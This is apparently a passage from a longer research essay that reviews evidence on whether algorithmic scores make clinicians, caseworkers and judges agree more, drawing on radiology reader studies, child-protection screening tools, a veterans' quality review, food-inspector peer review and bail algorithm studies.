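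*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports a large gain in agreement about whether an image shows an abnormality, which is closer to an opinion. Kendall's tau-b, which measures how similarly people rank cases and is 1 when they agree perfectly, rose from 0.26 (interval 0.11–0.46) to 0.72 (0.59–0.83). In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, where the patients had brittle bone disease, agreement about each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74. That is a bigger rise than in the hip fracture study, although the task was similar.

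Seeing an algorithm's measurements does not guarantee that clinicians will agree more either. Dy and colleagues cite an earlier Ki67 study in which ten pathologists assessed 72 slides. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, went from 0.69 to 0.72, a difference that could be due to chance. Those pathologists worked with whole slides, whereas Dy and colleagues used small tissue cores to avoid disagreement about which part of the tumour to count. In a bone age study that Zhao and colleagues cite, the ICC was 0.980 both with and without software, presumably because the readers already agreed too closely to improve much.

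A better explanation may be how far readers move towards the output. In the three Ki67 samples where the pathologists' unaided average was furthest from the software's figure, the average moved between 89 and 106 percent of the way to it. These pathologists gave the software nearly all the weight, while the British doctors who saw a cancer risk calculator gave it an average weight of 0.54. The prostate readers kept their original rating 94 percent of the time.

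The timing of the output may affect how much readers change their ratings. Ponsiglione and colleagues point to an earlier study of the same prostate software that had a washout period between rounds. In that study, kappa for whether a scan reached the second-highest category rose from 0.22 to 0.36. But it also used an older version of the rating scale, and its readers had more room to improve. None of these studies varied the type or timing of the output alone, so neither explanation has been properly tested.

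### Did readers converge on the right answer?

In the Ki67 study, pathologists mostly agreed more when they saw the same software output. Their average error fell from 5.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and the software corrected some mistakes that most of them had shared. For example, one sample's true figure was 19.8 percent, just below the threshold for treatment. 89 percent of the pathologists put it above the threshold without the software, and 87 percent put it below with the software. The majority changed from wrong to right, but agreement on this sample fell slightly.

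The software's figures were off by an average of 1.5 points, so its output alone would have been perfectly consistent and slightly more accurate than the estimates of the pathologists who reviewed it. (Dy and colleagues give 0.6 points, but errors in opposite directions cancel in their average.) Its worst error was giving 33.9 percent for a sample whose true figure was 27.8. Influenced by that output, the pathologists gave an average of 32.3. Their estimates were still closer to the true figure than their unaided ones, most of which were far too low.

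Dratsch, Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the software is wrong more often, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They told 27 radiologists that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

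| Experience | Correct ratings when suggestion was right | Correct ratings when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence of automation bias, which experience reduced but didn't eliminate. The table also shows how a shared algorithm can divide readers. The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points when the suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. However, every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would have been without one.

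*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not apply directly to practice, because the system was simulated. A tool that gave the wrong category for almost a third of mammograms would also probably soon lose its users' trust.

A smaller experiment from July 2026 used a real commercial tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool. The researchers chose many cases that the tool had got wrong. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at those images slightly less intently than they had unaided.

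False alarms did less harm. When the tool marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent unaided. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when working alone, but only two did with the tool, even though it marked three areas. The tool gave those areas low scores, which may have reassured the readers.

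Bad advice from an algorithm can make readers both less accurate and less consistent. If 71 percent of readers catch a cancer, two readers picked at random will disagree about it 41 percent of the time. If bad advice lowers the share who catch it to 39 percent, they will disagree 48 percent of the time. The real figures would depend on how the misses were spread across cases.

Groups of readers can also reject a wrong output, so some disagreement with the software can be worth keeping. In the study of children with brittle bone disease, most of the radiologists contradicted the software 86 times, and they were right 76 times. These figures leave out the times when most of them accepted the software's mistakes, so they don't show how often the radiologists overruled it when they should have.

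How much this agreement is worth depends on the radiologist. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, counted who was right when a radiologist and the software disagreed. Consultants were right in 45 percent of these cases and junior residents in 33 percent. If everyone had copied the software, the consultants would have avoided their mistakes in these cases but also lost their correct answers.

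Doctors sometimes have good reasons to revise a rating after seeing an algorithm's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who revised their ratings said about equally often that the software had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the software. Revising a rating for either reason can increase agreement, but only residents who had overlooked something took another look at the image.

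Warnings may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound practitioners, describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### How differently radiologists respond

It's hard to learn much about differences between individuals from small reader studies, because five or six readers may not be typical. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists and 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a chest X-ray showed each of 15 conditions. Yu and colleagues compared each radiologist's average error with and without access to the software's estimates.

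The effect on individual radiologists ranged from reducing their error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. These differences are meaningful because the radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point improvement to an 8.9-point worsening.

Some of this range is due to chance. After adjusting for that, Yu and colleagues still found that the same software improved the performance of the half of radiologists who responded best by an average of 0.47 points and made the other half worse by 0.36.

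It was also hard to predict who would benefit. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without the software made no reliable difference. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit much more when Yu and colleagues measured starting accuracy and improvement on the same patients, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used different patients for the two measurements. Using the same patients can make the software look more helpful to weaker radiologists than it is, because someone who does badly on a set of X-rays partly through bad luck will probably do better the next time, with or without help.

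So radiologists who were more accurate without the software were generally still more accurate with it. Yu and colleagues studied accuracy rather than agreement, and two radiologists with the same average error can disagree about many patients. But the radiologists' responses to the software varied, and in the theory of blending scores with opinions, such variation is the main way inconsistency returns.

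Other studies have found that software narrows the gap between junior and senior doctors. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, radiologists used written scan reports to classify deposits in the neck arteries. Without help, junior radiologists matched the reference answer 62 percent of the time and senior ones 77 percent. With help from the language model DeepSeek-R1, they matched it 88 and 92 percent of the time, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to less than 5.

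These results may differ because some readers already knew their task better than others. The unaided junior radiologists in the carotid study barely agreed with the reference answers after correction for chance (kappa 0.04), so they had a lot to gain from almost any competent advice. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study were doing a much more routine task.

The software's accuracy mattered more than the radiologist's characteristics. Radiologists' errors fell by an average of 0.7 points when the software's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, but rose by 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Only 371 of the radiologists' estimates were in that last group, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate one. Overestimates by the software also did more harm than underestimates of the same size, which seems to conflict with the mammography experiment, where missed cancers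 were the bigger problem. However, that experiment asked readers to decide whether to recall a patient, while this study asked them for a probability, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from their result.

### From reader studies to the clinic

Screening programmes show how much clinicians disagree in ordinary work. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, and arbitration settles disagreements about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the records of 401,682 women and 192 readers from 2012 to 2014. They included only cases where the second reader reported not having seen the first reader's decision.

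The two readers agreed on 93.6 percent of women attending for the first time and 97.2 percent of those who had attended before. Most of this agreement was on women neither reader wanted to recall. Among women whom at least one reader would have recalled, both chose recall for only 48 percent of first-time attenders and 46 percent of previous attenders.

Pairs of readers with high recall rates disagreed the most. Quinn and colleagues infer that the extra women these readers recalled differed from reader to reader, which is pattern noise.

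The screening data also show how kappa can mislead. Kappa was 0.62 for both first-time and returning attenders, even though the readers disagreed more than twice as often about first-time attenders. Among returning women, kappa was higher for those who turned out to have cancer (0.80) than for those who did not (0.51), even though the readers agreed less often about the women with cancer (about 90 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent). A kappa from a reader study may therefore not apply in a clinic, where the mix of cases is different. In the hip fracture study, about a third of the children had a broken femoral neck, far more than in an ordinary emergency department.

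The readers may also be unusual. Only 14 percent of the participants in the Ki67 study were practising pathologists, and many had retired. They were told to count 500 cells, but half of the unaided readings took less than 8 seconds, so many participants were probably estimating by eye. A laboratory that counts carefully would have less inconsistency for the software to remove. Dy and colleagues also excluded 26 of the 116 people who completed the survey because at least one of their answers was off by more than 20 points. They report similar trends with everyone included, but the exclusions remove some of the variation that a noise audit is supposed to find.

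Reader studies are as artificial as other noise audits, and few last long enough for participants to lose interest in the software, as Virginia's judges seem to have done with their risk score. The effect on agreement could instead grow over time if clinicians come to rely on the software and stop forming their own view first.

Quinn and colleagues recommend judging AI-assisted screening against the existing variation between human readers. To allow this comparison, a trial would have to report how often two people disagree when they independently read the same mammograms with the software, not only the average number of cancers found and women recalled. The comparison figure for England is 6.4 disagreements per 100 women attending for the first time.

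## Do caseworkers and officials agree more when an algorithm scores the case?

Public agencies decide hundreds of thousands of cases a year on matters such as asylum, disability benefits and child protection, and the outcome often depends heavily on which official gets the file. A few agencies now give officials a risk score. In child protection, the best-studied example, decisions have moved towards the score on average. It is less clear whether officials now agree with one another more, because most researchers measure how often officials follow the tool rather than how often two officials would make the same decision on the same case.

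### How much officials differ without an algorithm

Some of the widest gaps are in American asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 percent. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success with one judge and 88 percent with another. If those two judges received comparable cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 percent of them. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* points out that it is reasonable to assume cases are comparable where courts assign them at random.

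Grant rates in Miami varied widely across the court, not just between the two most extreme judges. Half of the judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50 percent above or below the court's average. If that average were 40 percent, half the judges would have rates below 20 percent or above 60 percent.

Disability judges seem to differ just as much. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, cites a 2013 report by the Administrative Conference of the United States in which their grant rates ran from 4 to 98 percent. The range spans judges in different offices, so differences in local caseloads may explain part of it. More recent asylum figures suggest the problem persists. The Star Tribune reports that immigration judges approved 35 percent of applications nationwide between 2018 and 2023, and that one judge in Minnesota approved 11 percent.

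### How the Allegheny score works

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation. The worker has the caller's account and a county database with hundreds of facts about the family. Since August 2016, the worker has usually also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The details below come mainly from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova.

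The tool uses one statistical model to estimate the probability that the county will remove a child from home after an investigation, and another to estimate the probability that someone will report the child again. The software converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of cases. It scores every child in the report and shows the worker only the highest number. For example, if the highest scores among the children are 15 for another report and 17 for removal, the worker sees 17.

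A removal score of 18 or more for any child also triggers a flag called a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, workers can decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves. The flag doesn't depend on the other model's score, so a family that scores 20 for another report and 17 for removal would show a score of 20 but no flag.

### Decisions moved towards the score

Fogliato and colleagues compared 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the tool's launch with 10,946 from the 17 months after. They left out reports that the law requires the county to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse, because workers can't decide whether to investigate them.

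Before the launch, workers were only slightly more likely to screen in reports that the tool would have flagged than other reports. After the launch, the gap was large. Screen-in rates at each score had barely changed between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so the shift doesn't look like the continuation of an earlier trend. It also appeared among workers who had handled at least 500 reports in both periods, so staff turnover is an unlikely explanation.

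The screen-in rates also limit how much workers could have disagreed. The last two columns of this table give the highest possible rate of disagreement for an average pair in a large pool of workers, calculated with the formula from the theory section.

| Removal score, correctly calculated | Screened in before | Screened in after | Maximum disagreement before | Maximum disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
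| 18 or more | 65% | 77% | 46% | 35% |
| Below 18 | 61% | 49% | 48% | 50% |

The tool reduced the maximum possible disagreement among workers about the highest-risk families. For the others, about three-quarters of the total, it raised that maximum slightly, because workers had favoured investigation and were now evenly divided on whether to investigate. Actual disagreement could be far lower if workers mostly recognise the same reports as serious.

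The correlation between scores and screen-in rates rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Because it compares each score with the average decision at that score, it could be this high even if workers often disagreed about individual families.

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. The share of investigated reports that led the county to offer services to the family rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share that led it to reopen an earlier case rose from 11 to 16 percent.

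### When the score was wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that its software had been miscalculating scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In the study's data, the displayed score was correct for 22 percent of reports, too low for 53 percent and too high for 24 percent, although only about 10 percent of scores were off by more than 5 points. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 did not.

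The fault let researchers compare how workers treated families with the same displayed score but different true scores, a test that no agency could ethically have run on purpose. In an earlier conference paper with a somewhat different sample, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers did not simply follow the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions were usually justified. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose true score was higher and only 15 percent of the others.

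Workers also screened in about the same share of families who should have had a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. The need for a supervisor's approval may therefore have had little effect of its own. But the errors were not random, and families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families with the same correct score. Fogliato and colleagues therefore treat the results as good evidence that workers did not follow the tool blindly, but not as a precise measure of how well they corrected it.

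The evidence on wrongly flagged cases is much weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in 66 percent of all flagged cases and 57 percent of those wrongly flagged, which suggests they could spot some of the mistakes. The later analysis instead found signs of automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a family when a wrong flag appeared, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. But the analysis includes only 41 wrongly flagged reports, too few to settle the question.

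An incorrect score may or may not reduce agreement among workers. If every worker opens the database and notices the family's history, they will all depart from the score in the same direction. If only the more careful workers do so, workers will disagree, as experienced and inexperienced radiologists did when given incorrect suggestions. Fogliato and colleagues did not test which of these happened. They modeled some workers as more lenient than others but assumed that each worker's leniency stayed the same after the launch, so they could not tell whether lenient and strict workers had moved closer together.

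Allegheny's workers had also learned to assess families without a score. Fogliato and colleagues wonder whether workers who joined later would be as good at noticing errors. If they aren't, a new inconsistency could develop between staff trained before the tool was introduced and staff trained after.

### Frequent and rare overrides

Workers in Allegheny often overrode the tool, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. In the 2020 paper, they declined to investigate 34 percent of the flagged cases. Suppose an employment office uses software to sort jobseekers by their chance of finding work, and staff change the category for only 1 person in 100. The two override rates give very different amounts of information about consistency.

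| | Override rate | Minimum disagreement | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical employment office | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Allegheny, all flagged cases | 34% | 0% | 45% |
| Allegheny, wrongly flagged cases | 43% | 0% | 49% |

At the employment office, adherence to the algorithm is 99 percent, so decisions must be almost perfectly consistent, even if no one is checking the categories. In Allegheny, where adherence is 66 percent, workers could agree perfectly or disagree almost half the time, depending on whether they override the same flags. Narrowing that range would require a noise audit, or at least a comparison of workers with similar calls.

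Whether a worker can override a flag also depends on the supervisor. Suppose two workers each want to close a flagged case, but one's supervisor approves 90 percent of such requests and the other's approves 50 percent. The families' outcomes will often differ even though the workers agree. Requiring a supervisor's approval reduces the number of overrides, but it adds another person whose leniency can vary.

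### Two other child-protection tools

Allegheny introduced its tool for all its call workers at once. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. Consulting the score was voluntary, and teams did so in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

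Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Investigations did not increase, either overall or among children with high scores. Teams seem to have found the children who would benefit most from a visit, rather than simply choosing those with the highest risk. Meeting notes suggest that the score helped them focus on information it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Measuring only how often teams followed the score might have made the tool look like a failure.

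The main results concern children's health and which children the teams investigated. They don't show whether two teams would have agreed about the same family more often with the score than without it. The closest evidence is that teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children when they didn't have the score, but at a similar rate when they did. Treating children with the same score more alike is a form of consistency, but this result compares group averages, so it is better evidence about bias than about noise. Black children also made up only 4 percent of the sample.

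Meeting in teams may have reduced inconsistency before the algorithm was introduced. If individual estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Colleagues who discuss a case don't make independent estimates, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Different people from a pool of about 170 also attended on different days, so a family's outcome could still depend on who was there.

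Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a natural experiment in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, the county's computer system could show a risk score at morning screening meetings but not in the afternoon. They compared how decisions in the two sessions changed, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each linking one person to one report.

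Access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families and, when they did investigate, more likely to choose a less intrusive type of inquiry. The effects were modest, did not extend to higher-risk families and faded over time, much as Virginia's judges lost interest in their risk score. In Allegheny, by contrast, the tool clearly raised screen-in rates for the riskiest families. Allegheny's flags may explain part of that difference, but the counties also differ in other ways.

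For a low-risk family, the chance of an investigation therefore depended slightly on the time of day when a team discussed the report. Partial use of an algorithm can add inconsistency to an office in this way. Decisions might have become more consistent within each session but differed more between the two sessions. The average effects can't show whether the supervisors who led the morning meetings made more similar decisions than before.

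Haim and Vaithianathan also point out that the score omits the details of the current allegation. The law requires screeners to judge whether those details amount to harm or a serious risk of it, so they should sometimes depart from the score. Full adherence would suggest that they were not making this judgment.

### When the algorithm does not recommend an action

Algorithms that flag a person without recommending an action leave officials even more freedom. Georgia State University tested such a system with students who entered in 2016. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied the 520 students, out of 1,037 in the trial, whom the university assigned to intensive advising. Software alerted their advisors to students at academic risk. The advisors then met the students and chose from 20 types of help, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting careers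 counselling.

Five advisors worked on the programme over four years and recorded 5,269 meetings. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisors' interventions plausibly drew on information that an algorithm wouldn't have had. They tested whether the choice of help was related to a student's later results after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. Such a relationship is necessary to show expertise but doesn't prove it. The advisors' notes support the interpretation, as they often mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans.

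Another advisor might have learned different things from the same student, or given different advice after hearing the same story. The university could therefore use one algorithm to choose whom to contact and still give students very different advice. Automating the advice would have removed this variation, but it would also have lost the information that came from the conversations. Students in the programme had a graduation rate 7 percent higher after six years, although Georgia State was the only one of the eleven participating institutions where the benefit was significant.

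### Does a second human review help?

If officials disagree after seeing a score, an agency can ask someone else to check their work. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, has tested such checks on a very large scale, though its judges had no algorithm. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review". Staff attorneys read these drafts and sent the judge a memo about any legal error they found, so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

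The Board of Veterans' Appeals selected draft decisions for quality review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts were comparable. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a higher court reversed the Board. The estimates were precise enough to have revealed a meaningful benefit.

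They attribute the failure to the Board's use of quality review both to correct errors and to measure its own accuracy. Each error a reviewer recorded lowered the Board's accuracy figure, and internal records showed that finding mistakes conflicted with meeting its accuracy target. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a related article, found similar confusion about the purpose of quality assurance across three federal agencies.

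The Board continued to report high accuracy, claiming 94 percent for 2018, when it decided 62 percent more cases than in 2017. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports these figures but disputes that the Board had become so reliable. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the Board still checked a random sample of drafts each month but had not fully assessed what caused the most common errors.

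Ho and colleagues measured appeals and reversals rather than differences between judges, but the programme's design suggests that it could have done little to make judges agree more. If reviewers check 10 percent of drafts and object to 6 percent of those, they can directly change only 0.6 percent of decisions. Reviewers also looked for legal errors, and when the evidence could support either result, one judge might grant a claim and another refuse it without either making such an error.

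Food inspectors in King County, Washington, tried a different kind of review. Ho and Becky Elias, a manager in the county's health department, randomly assigned half of the food safety staff to peer review, while the other half worked as usual. For 16 weeks, the inspectors in the peer review group spent one day a week inspecting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair took turns leading the inspection and recorded violations separately. At weekly meetings, the group discussed the rules that had caused the most confusion.

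The joint visits were in effect a noise audit, and inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed nearly 60 percent of the time. An inspection covers many separate rules, so this figure is probably not comparable with how often two officials disagree about a single yes-or-no decision.

Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors recorded by 17 to 19 percent. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to report violations, so the differences between inspectors shrank, though Ho does not say by how much in his account of the trial. Ho helped design the trial and advocates wider use of peer review, but random assignment makes his conclusion much stronger than an ordinary success story. Variation between Kentucky's judges could have fallen in the same way if the strictest judges had responded most to the state's bail recommendation.

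Inspectors' average counts moved closer together, which means level noise fell. The training probably reduced some pattern noise too, because it focused on specific rules that inspectors interpreted differently.

Peer review, unlike a supervisor's approval, doesn't require anyone to overrule someone else. The inspectors learned how their colleagues would have judged the same kitchen, agreed on what the rules meant, and then applied them when working alone. The veterans' judges received a memo only if a reviewer found an error, so most of them would rarely have learned that a colleague would have decided a case differently.

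In the 1960s, two decades before Congress ordered the sentencing guidelines, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss the sentences they planned to impose. Theodore Levin, a judge in Detroit, reported that the meetings affected the sentence in a third of cases. His figure shows that judges were willing to change their minds after hearing from colleagues, but some changes could have moved a sentence further from what other judges would have given.

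## Do overrides add enough information to justify the variation?

An override can improve a decision if the reviewer knows something that the algorithm doesn't, which might justify some inconsistency between reviewers. In the most detailed study of this question, which covers bail judges in one American city, about 10 percent of judges made more accurate decisions than the algorithm alone would have, and 90 percent made less accurate ones.

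### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overrides in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. If a formula predicts a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema on a Friday night, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but its effect is obvious. Call workers in Allegheny County made a similar correction when they noticed family histories that were missing from faulty risk scores.

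If only half of the reviewers ask about the professor's health, the reviewers will disagree, but those who override will be right. Banning overrides would make them all agree, but they would all be wrong. An override that comes from a bad mood, or from a fact that doesn't help predict the outcome, adds variation without making the decision more accurate.

Reviewers may override too often because they mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Suppose an algorithm's recommendations are right 80 percent of the time, and a reviewer overrides 18 percent of them at random. Only a fifth of those overrides will be right, so overall accuracy falls from 80 to about 69 percent. If all mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer breaks even only by overriding cases in which the algorithm is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate.

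### Outcomes that nobody sees

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges can do this, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 still gives the shares of judges as 90 and 10 percent. The more detailed figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

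The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for the about 16 percent of defendants who have the highest score for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges receive a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also contains information that the tool does not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant is homeless. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes.

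By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The share of released defendants who commit misconduct is therefore a natural measure of a judge's accuracy. But when a judge detains someone whom the tool would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done, so researchers can't look up how the tool's recommendations would have turned out. If they assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

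Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by using the way the court assigns cases. Which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people who arrive on the same shift, so the judges see similar defendants. Suppose that three judges release 80, 90 and 95 percent of defendants with risk scores below some cutoff, and that 12, 13 and 13.5 percent of the people they release commit misconduct. A straight line through these points reaches 14 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below the cutoff, as it would if it applied the cutoff automatically. Repeating the calculation for other cutoffs gives the tool's expected misconduct rate at a range of release rates.

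The researchers then compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise, strict judges could look skilled just because they release fewer risky people, as in this invented example.

| | Release rate | Misconduct among those released | Tool's misconduct at the same release rate | Judge compared with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 12% | 10% | 2 points worse |
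| Judge B | 90% | 13% | 14% | 1 point better |

Judge A has the lower misconduct rate but is the less accurate of the two, because the tool could have released as many people with less misconduct. The comparison also separates leniency from skill. A judge who agrees with the tool about who is riskiest, but prefers to release more people, will override many recommendations and still match the tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

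### What the judges' overrides achieved

Judges overrode 18 percent of the tool's recommendations overall, 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain. They still paid attention to the tool, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

The overrides mostly made decisions worse. At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to an average of 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

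The comparison with random release is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 percent. The comparison also implies that judges detained people who were much safer than those they released, which would be odd. Among released defendants, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the city had released everyone. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, only about 9 percent of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. If the true rate for releasing everyone were one point higher, which is within the margin of error, the 9 percent would rise to about 15.

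The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is stronger. Its standard error is 6 points, and it holds up under several other methods. In one, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and set bounds for the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

The results also suggest considerable pattern noise, because judges with similar release rates had different misconduct rates. A judge at the 90th percentile had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than one at the 10th. If two such judges each released 83 percent of the same group, and defendants behaved the same way whoever released them, the judges would have to disagree about at least 11 percent of the defendants. Chance explains only part of the gap, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period helped predict performance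 in the second.

Better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, so a court that monitored only override rates couldn't tell a judge who corrects the tool's mistakes from one who adds new ones. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Only a background in law enforcement was a significant predictor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

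### Why some judges did better

Angelova and colleagues put judges in the better group if the estimated probability that they did worse than the tool was below 90 percent, so the group probably includes some who were slightly worse. On average, though, its members had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the other judges were 3.5 points above it.

The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts in the tool. Both models would have produced nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the tool's, which shows that the two groups used those facts in much the same way. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions and the weaker judges underperformed theirs, which suggests that information outside the tool helped the better judges and misled the weaker ones.

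For example, the weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicts misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors that do predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race.

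Some of the weaker judges' variation was occasion noise, because their decisions depended partly on unrelated cases they had recently heard. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Misconduct among those released barely changed, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little. The release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants, with no significant change for white defendants. The better judges showed no detectable reaction.

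The better judges may prevent misconduct as well as predict it, since they more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. The weaker judges were 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. Because the study counts anyone who can't pay as detained, some of the overrides may have been accidental. For example, a judge might set bail at $5,000, expecting the defendant to pay the usual 10 percent deposit. If the defendant doesn't have $500, the judge has in effect overridden a recommendation to release.

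If the better judges do have useful information, a court might be able to use it without accepting the variation. Angelova and colleagues suggest adding such information to the algorithm, which would then give it the same weight in every case. Overrides would still be useful for facts too rare to include, like the broken leg. Letting only the best judges override would be harder, because the estimates are generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

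### A trial in which the tool did worse

The result of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. In a random half, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment for either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases where the judge had not seen it and 25 percent of cases where the judge had.

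Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more or less accurate. *Man and machine* similarly concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. It would have imposed cash bail on many more people who would not have committed misconduct, and caused more errors overall about new violent crime.

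The results may differ because the Dane County tool was stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Only about 5 percent of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so by that measure most of the tool's cash bail recommendations had to be false alarms, however well it ranked defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool's actual recommendations, which is the comparison a court needs when deciding whether to automate decisions with that tool.

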